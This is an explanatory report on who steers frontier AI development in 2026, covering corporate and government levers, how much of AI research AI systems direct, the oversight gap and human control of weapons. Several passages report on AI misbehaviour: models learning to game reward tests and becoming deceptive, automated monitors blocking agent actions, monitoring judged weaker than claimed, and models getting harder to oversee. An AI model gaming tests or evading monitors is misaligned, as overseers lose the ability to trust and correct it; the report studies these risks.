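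Investors pay for the chips, and they can raise a company's costs by withholding money or selling its shares. Anthropic raised a record $81 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Its shares rose 8% after it announced the training delay, according to a Financial Times report cited by HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. They fell below their listing price for the first time in premarket trading on the day Axios published employees' doubts about unreleased models, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. A single day's price can have many causes, but the 8% rise gives no sign that shareholders would punish a six-week delay.

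Staff can refuse, resign or go public. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that his post about the dangers of AI had more than 115 million views. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto credits the resignation with making safety concerns mainstream shortly before Amodei called for a slowdown that month. OpenAI had lost several senior safety staff by August. Andrew Freedman, head of the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause.

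Employees have also acted together. In July, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI backed it publicly. *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Huxiu, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, objected the same day, although Meta's chief scientist had signed. Employees have power because companies need them to do research, so they would have less if AI systems took over more of that research.

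Chip makers could refuse to supply a company, but the best-known refusals have come from governments. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. Nvidia held the chips throughout, but the government decided whether they could go to China. The United States is also organising the countries in the supply chain through Pax Silica, a group it launched in 2025 and announced plans to expand in June 2026 (The National, *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026).

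Electricity suppliers can delay a connection or cut one off. A Texas law of June 2025, Senate Bill 6, requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to be ready for disconnection in a grid emergency. The law protects other customers from blackouts, so a disconnection could interrupt a training run for reasons unrelated to the model. Companies can also generate their own power. Elon Musk's company xAI ran its first Colossus site in Memphis partly on gas turbines, and the county health department, which could have refused, gave it a permit for 15 of them in July 2025.

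Governments can steer AI development through their purchases as well as their laws. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to remove protections from its technology. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns, while critics say its agreement leaves broad room for military use. The department changed its supplier, but Anthropic went on to develop new models and list its shares.

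### What governments had in place in December 2026

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Under the accord, each company sets up internal controls on its models and a team to check them, appoints an external auditor, and forms an independent board committee to oversee the work.

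The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditor's work itself has no deadline, so a company could meet every date before its auditor had finished examining anything.

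The accord also creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It isn't legally enforceable, and the heads of several other technology companies, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports.

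A separate federal review of frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June, is also voluntary. The government had not published the review's framework by September, when the advocacy group ARI and its allies asked Trump to release it in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what the reviewers looked for or what happened if they found it.

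In early December The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. While testing unreleased models, each company had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and both had told the government before the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. These measures partly serve the agency's apparent aim, but the companies still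 decided for themselves whether to continue.

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, sets out plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham has indicated these principles should come before a British AI bill.

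| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal review of frontier models | Running; framework unpublished as of September | No |
| White House accord | Signed by six companies, with first deadlines on 31 December | No |
| National Security Agency's request | Reported; the companies announced no pause | No |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for 2027 | No |
| US export controls on chips | In force | Yes, on those who export the chips |

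The only binding measure in the table limits where chips go rather than what their owners train. According to Mathur, Amodei has proposed a law that would let regulators block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. Until a law like that passes, the US government must rely largely on persuasion to influence domestic training runs. Its influence may still be considerable, because it buys models, licenses chip exports and can label a company a supply chain risk.

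### Do people steer, does competition, or does nobody?

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks people steer AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. On this view, identifiable people are responsible for the direction of development, and others in the same posts could have chosen a different one.

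Many of their employees put more weight on competition. *Pacing the Frontier*, which they signed, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, as saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If they are right, replacing every chief executive would change little, because the successors would face the same competition.

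In *Are We In Control?*, the computer scientist Lee (2024) doubts the usual view that technology results from deliberate, top-down decisions. Lee gives a major role to a chaotic evolutionary process in which technology and society change each other, so even if every design decision were ethical, this would offer little assurance against bad outcomes. Coding tools may be an example. Programmers who paid for Claude to save themselves work were not choosing to automate AI research, but their demand rewarded improvement in the skill that AI systems now use to help build other AI systems.

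In June 2026, Anthropic called for an option to slow or pause AI development, which seems at first to support the competition view. The company wrote that it would expect to slow down if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It conceded that one company could pause immediately, but said this would mostly change who was in front. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, told CNN, "all I have is a gas pedal" (Isidore, *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself*).

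Five months later the company delayed a run on its own, without the verification it had called for. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where leading US companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but at most a quarter of the lead over a Chinese one. Anthropic could evidently delay by some weeks despite competition, but that is poor evidence that it could have delayed by a year.

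Who steers AI development also depends on the goal. Anthropic's leaders control whether their next run starts in January, but they have no comparable means of slowing the whole frontier, which the company called for in June. That call did not make its rivals stop. Sceptics suspected that Anthropic, as a market leader, wanted to keep its rivals from catching up. Hindustan Times raises this suspicion but judges the company's leaders sincere.

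The same people's choices partly create this competition, though. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence induces others to race. A company can therefore be right that it is under pressure while also putting pressure on everyone else.

The events of September make it harder to blame rivalry between companies alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed embedding independent evaluators in AI companies and coordinating first among companies in democracies, then internationally. According to Alberto, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's response was hostile. Amodei had already warned that some useful forms of coordination between companies would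 need government support for legal reasons. The leaders of the main US laboratories could agree in public but still lacked the power to act together, and two governments that might have given them that power were competing with each other.

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* that people might still have ways to reverse course after AI can improve itself, but might be collectively unwilling to use them because the benefits would be so hard to give up. In that case, no rival or AI system would have taken the decision from them.

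On 24 November 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their strongest internal models could be released safely. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says that some of these insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold models back even at a cost, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

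Holding back a release does much less to steer AI development than holding back a training run, because a model the public never sees can still help to build the next one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic described a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release but that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Employees who persuade a company not to release a model may therefore change very little about where development goes.

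The November reports fit two explanations of why both companies kept building models that some of their own staff feared. One is competitive pressure, since a researcher quoted in Fortune (2026) said companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The simpler explanation is that the leaders disagreed with the worried employees. Amodei believes that Anthropic can build AI safely and says the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Showing that competition steers development would require a case where leaders wanted to stop but couldn't.

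Lee's view better explains how the companies got into this position. The reported causes include reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for passing tests and can learn to game them. Rewarding success on tests is a reasonable engineering decision, and it can produce a deceptive model even if nobody wants one. Lee's view is less good at explaining what happened next, because after employees reported the problem, particular people decided to continue training despite the warning.

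Better evidence should be available in January 2027. HuffPost Greece reports that Anthropic may extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. If its leaders judge the safeguards inadequate and wait while rivals train, the case that people steer at least their own company becomes much stronger. If they judge the safeguards inadequate but start training anyway because a rival has moved ahead, the competition view will have the example it has lacked. If they start in January with safeguards they consider good enough, that will do little to settle the question.

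## How much of AI research is already directed by AI?

AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and choose a growing share of the steps between a research goal and its result. People still choose most of the goals. Companies and journalists often fail to distinguish between writing code, choosing steps and choosing goals, so a headline about how much research AI "drives" may describe little more than how much of the code AI wrote.

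In the data-centre case, writing the code means producing the scripts for the training run. Choosing the next step means deciding what to try after an experiment fails, and choosing the goal means deciding that the company wants a model for month-long engineering projects. An AI system that only writes code has little influence on the direction of research, but one that chooses the next steps can have a good deal without setting a goal, because those steps determine which designs reach the head of research.

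### Writing the code

Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's codebase. By May 2026, the share was over 80%. Anthropic counted lines merged into production that it could trace to Claude. This probably understates Claude's share, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other software. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code.

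The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Still, there is much more code to check. An engineer who spent half an hour a day checking new code in 2024 would need four hours to check eight times as much at the same pace.

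OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the total running time of the company's agents was below the total working time of its research staff until June 2026. By mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But running time measures effort, so an agent that runs all day without making progress adds as much to the total as one that spends the day solving the problem.

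### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested how well its models choose what to try next in research. It took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that sent the session off course. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. It favored Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, over the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026.

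The test counted how often Claude made a better choice than the researcher, so The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* was wrong to report that Claude "matched" the human's judgement at these rates. A model that always agreed with the researcher would have repeated all 129 detours.

Anthropic chose moments when the human had room to improve, so the percentages don't compare models and researchers fairly. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time when the researcher has gone astray and 20% otherwise, researchers would have to go astray in over 68% of their decisions for it to make the better choice more than half the time. Anthropic's researchers presumably go astray less often than that.

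The second set of moments also shows that the judge didn't simply favour whatever Claude proposed, though it could still have been somewhat biased towards its own family of models. The 13-point rise between models is more informative than either percentage alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. With only 129 of these moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

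While that test measured what models could choose, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined which decisions people leave to Claude in practice. It covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Claude made about 80% of execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

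Planning in this sense includes both goals and next steps, so Claude's 30% could be mostly choices of approach. The method also weights trivial and crucial decisions equally. The study covers users in general, not AI laboratories, and it leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. People probably make fewer of the decisions when they aren't there to answer questions, so the human share across all use may well be lower than 70%.

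The people who knew most about their task delegated the most work to Claude. An expert's instruction typically led to 12 actions by Claude, compared with about five for a novice's. Novices achieved a success that Anthropic could verify, for example through passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with intermediate or greater expertise. Because the people who delegated more in these sessions also tended to get what they wanted more often, delegating the execution is poor evidence that someone has lost practical control.

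At OpenAI, people still step in often during longer tasks. They intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to an index the company published in September (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*). The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where an AI system identifies a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without a person. "Led" means AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

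The 26% therefore falls under deciding the next steps, since Claude was leading tasks that people had given it. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the work as "driven by" Claude, which could suggest that Claude also decides where the research is going.

Claude models also did the rating. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and organised them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Written records may also overstate Claude's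 contribution, because an agent logs everything it does, whereas a researcher who spends a morning thinking may leave one message.

Estimates of AI's share of the work depend heavily on how it is measured, as an older survey shows. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and found that they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). Six months later, the share that Claude led was under 1%, according to the index. Claude had not become less capable in between, so "full delegation" in the survey must have been a less demanding standard than "leads" in the index.

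The sharp rise to 26% may also exaggerate how fast the work changed. If Claude went from doing slightly less than most of a task to slightly more, the task would move from AL3 to AL4 and the share would jump, though the researcher might hardly notice. By August over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3, one level below "leads". The index could rise steeply again for the same reason.

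Anthropic has also tested agents that choose every step themselves. It regularly gives Claude code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that real training runs would speed up less. In another project, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, though the result didn't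 transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

In both tests, people chose the problem and how to score it in advance, and the agents could improve their scores by trial and error. The results are therefore weaker evidence about research where nobody can say beforehand what would count as success.

### Choosing the goal

OpenAI says that people there still decide what the research should aim at, which findings deserve more work, and when to scale up, halt or release a system. When the company sorted the output of its coding agents by type of research work, high-level planning was still a minimal share in August 2026, even though agents were doing more of every type. But the volume of text is a weak guide to who chooses the goals, because an instruction as short as "Train a model for month-long projects" could take many thousands of lines of code to carry out.

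Counting how often people adopt a goal that an AI system proposed would be more informative. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track something close to this, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. It also cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. A company with systems like that has a good reason to let them filter its ideas.

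AI labs may also have little choice but to let AI narrow down their research ideas. In the account that called for an option to pause AI development, Anthropic wrote that its staff now have far more new ideas, initiatives and tools than they can pursue. Someone has to shortlist these. If an AI system does, people still choose the goal, but the system controls which options they choose from.

Anthropic also considers the objection that Claude remains an assistant as long as people choose the problems, because that choice matters most. The company replies that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. On that view, research could speed up a great deal even if Claude never developed good judgement about goals, and each researcher would direct much more work than before. This answer is convincing about speed but leaves open who steers,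 because a researcher who directs ten times as much work has a tenth of the time to think about each part.

OpenAI plans to let AI systems choose some of the goals. It says it now has an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune reports that this second system could set its own research questions.

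For now, OpenAI's managers can redirect research quickly. On 7 August 2026, they restricted work on Astra after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power allotted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allotment for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. In practice, the managers controlled which models the chips trained, but the restriction hardly reduced total training.

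### How much faster research has become

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October 2026. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing wasn't the cause. If both central estimates are right, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

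The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that most of the gain came from people using models as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. The acceleration is therefore strong evidence that AI is doing useful work, but only weakly supports the claim that AI is choosing the direction of research.

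In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates, reporting that they were around 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't translate into an equal gain for the company. For example, if AI makes people 12 times faster at 55% of the work and leaves the rest unchanged, the company becomes only about twice as fast, because the total time falls to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of what it was. The unchanged part then takes up about nine-tenths of the remaining time. If that part consists of people reading plans and deciding whether to approve them, a company in a hurry will be tempted to cut it.

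Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The benchmarks also cover tasks that are easy to verify, which could inflate the estimate. However, METR's expectations don't seem to have biased it upward, since METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

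Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly and credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have had newer results in mind, or may have used the term loosely for any help AI gives in building its successors. The October report rests on measurements, so it deserves more weight until the company publishes new ones.

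Some researchers distrust the whole discussion. According to Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train". Companies that sell AI benefit from a reputation for rapid progress, which is a good reason to discount the employee polls and the counts of code. It is harder to discount METR's results for this reason, because METR takes no payment for its evaluations.

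### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, define the oversight gap as the oversight that AI research needs minus the oversight that people and their tools achieve. Oversight in their sense requires understanding the research process and using that understanding to steer it toward the desired results, for example by reviewing AI-written code for errors. They distinguish the oversight a company achieves from its capacity for oversight, because a company may have enough reviewers and still skip reviews to save money.

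The gap can widen even while oversight improves. Suppose a team produces 100 changes a week that need review and reviews 80 of them, leaving a gap of 20. If AI then triples the number of changes and better tools double the number the team can review, the team reviews 160 out of 300, leaving a gap of 140. But if AI also became reliable enough that only half of the changes needed review, the team could review all 150 of them.

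Automation can increase the amount of oversight achieved. Researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it, unless they spend that time making models more capable. Companies can also monitor agents continuously, which few human employees would accept. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it was taken. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passed about 50 of the most urgent to people, according to Mint.

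People therefore looked at about one flagged transcript in 2,000. No human team could check a billion decisions a month, so without automated monitoring, hardly any would be checked. But the reviewers' practical control now depends on whether the system sends them the right 50 transcripts.

Automation also raises the need for oversight. Agents produce more work per hour than people do, and if models improve faster, each decision to train the next one matters more. People may also find the results harder to understand, and those who no longer do the work themselves may lose the knowledge needed to spot mistakes. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes. The company tested this reviewer on bugs that engineers had missed and that had caused incidents on the claude.ai website. It found that the reviewer would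 have caught about a third of them.

One reason Chan and colleagues give to expect better oversight is that agents leave detailed records, including their written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are getting harder to oversee, so this advantage may be shrinking.

### Whether the safeguards have kept up

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues, threat by threat, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In its February 2026 report, it rated the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as very low. METR (2026) reviewed the section on that risk and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion.

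METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's later claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

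A risk that is low because capabilities are limited can't be expected to stay low as they grow. METR estimates that capabilities are growing twice as fast as before, which leaves Anthropic less time to find a better basis for its claim that the risk is low. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the November findings that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed it.

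## Do people still decide in weapons, power grids and vehicles?

In weapons, power grids and driverless cars, people set the rules and can usually stop the machine, but many decisions come too fast or too often for anyone to judge each one. Soldiers and engineers have worked with fast automatic systems for decades, so their experience is better evidence of what a person with the final say can do than the short history of automated AI research.

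### What the American rule requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Just Security explains that the Pentagon distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which roughly match what academics call "human in the loop", from operator-supervised ones, where a person is "on the loop" and can step in. Fully autonomous weapons don't need a person in either role. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the ambiguous phrase about human judgment from the 2012 version.

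The 2023 wording may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but on 16 September Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 text as the rule. In June, a Senate committee approved a bill that would spell out what human judgment involves. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that operators would need ways to supervise and stop a weapon, and the military would have to record how targets were selected. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon.

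The directive covers only weapons, so software that suggests targets to an officer seems to fall outside it, even though its suggestions may largely determine whom the military attacks. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore proposes treating the software "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

Practice also falls short of the department's own guidelines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) recounts that four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with those guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample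 is small and some projects were at an early stage, but a person can't usefully supervise a weapon that nobody monitors. The military also plans to use many more autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

### How long people get to check a target

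At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that an approval button alone doesn't demonstrate control. Mysyshyn cited Ukraine, where AI has cut the time some decisions take from hours to minutes, Military Times reports.

Much shorter reviews reportedly took place in Gaza. In a 2024 investigation for *+972 Magazine*, Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, an AI system that they said had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although the officers understood that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military disputed this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

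At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. More time wouldn't have helped much if the officer checked only the target's sex, because that check wouldn't reveal that the system had mistaken one man for another. Under the approval threshold worked out earlier, accepting suggestions that are right 90% of the time makes sense only if the harm from a wrong strike is less than nine times the benefit of a right one. The law of war also requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, whatever the average benefit.

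American forces have aimed for a similar pace. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps wanted to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour using Maven, a system that combines battlefield data. A targeting cell of about 20 people was doing work that had taken more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions an hour equally, they would have 72 seconds for each one. But the 1,000 was a goal and included decisions to reject a target, so it doesn't show how long anyone considered an actual strike.

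### Two false alarms

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile because of its flight path. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide. They could have held fire, and the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and they had little information from outside the battery to check its reading against.

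Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), nobody ordered that shot. The crew made the launchers ready while the system was in automatic mode, and it fired. Both crews were supervising their weapons in the sense the directive uses, and their supervision failed.

In the Soviet Union twenty years earlier, a person's refusal to believe the machine did matter. On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American nuclear missile on its way, then four more. Petrov's job was to pass warnings up the chain of command, but he reported this one as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States wouldn't start a war with five missiles, he doubted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken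 sunlight reflecting off high clouds for launches.

Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have recognised the error themselves, so nobody can say that he alone prevented a war. But he did change what they heard, when they would have had only minutes to respond. He had slightly more time than the Patriot crews and, unlike them, had reasons for doubt that didn't come from the machine. He knew what an attack should look like, and a separate set of sensors didn't show the one the satellites reported.

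In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not define control or provide for inspections. It also covered only the decision, while the danger in 1983 came from the warning that decision-makers would have relied on. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review had gone further and committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision.

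The Senate committee's 2026 bill would put the narrower promise into American law by prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But as Liang points out, it omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to select nuclear targets. A president could then make the final decision without AI but choose from options that an AI system had drawn up. This is agenda control, and the president would have very little time to ask for another option.

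### Can limits set beforehand replace a person watching?

Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when he urged Britain to regulate autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely through two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, including plain facts such as whether an object is a tank. The tracing condition requires the system's acts to be traceable to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of them. An officer who presses a button without understanding the target or the machine doesn't meet the tracing condition.

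Governments have taken up similar ideas in talks under the United Nations convention on conventional weapons, but they now prefer the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Their 2025 draft would require the effects of autonomous weapons to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using them. Decisions in the talks require consensus, so a single government can block a treaty.

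Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition, because they can't follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to everything morally relevant around them. Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks this standard is too strict. A thermostat can't detect that a visitor with a medical condition needs a warmer room, but the person who set it still controls it. If the visitor falls ill, that person has used their control badly.

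Wood argues that people can control a weapon by setting limits before they release it. They can restrict its range, attack at a time and place with few civilians, and specify which sensor readings count as a target. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", where people write the rules, and the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out, and argues that control depends on the policy loop. For this control to work, the people who deploy the weapon must be competent and act in good faith, and the weapon must not learn new behaviour in the field.

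Wood doesn't think that keeping a person involved in firing decisions guarantees control either. Wood calls a weapon "will-extending" if it carries out what a person has already decided. Software that recommends targets can become "will-offloading" if people defer to it and stop judging for themselves. By this standard, an officer who approves a suggested target in 20 seconds may have less control than one who plans an attack for days and then releases a weapon that nobody can call back.

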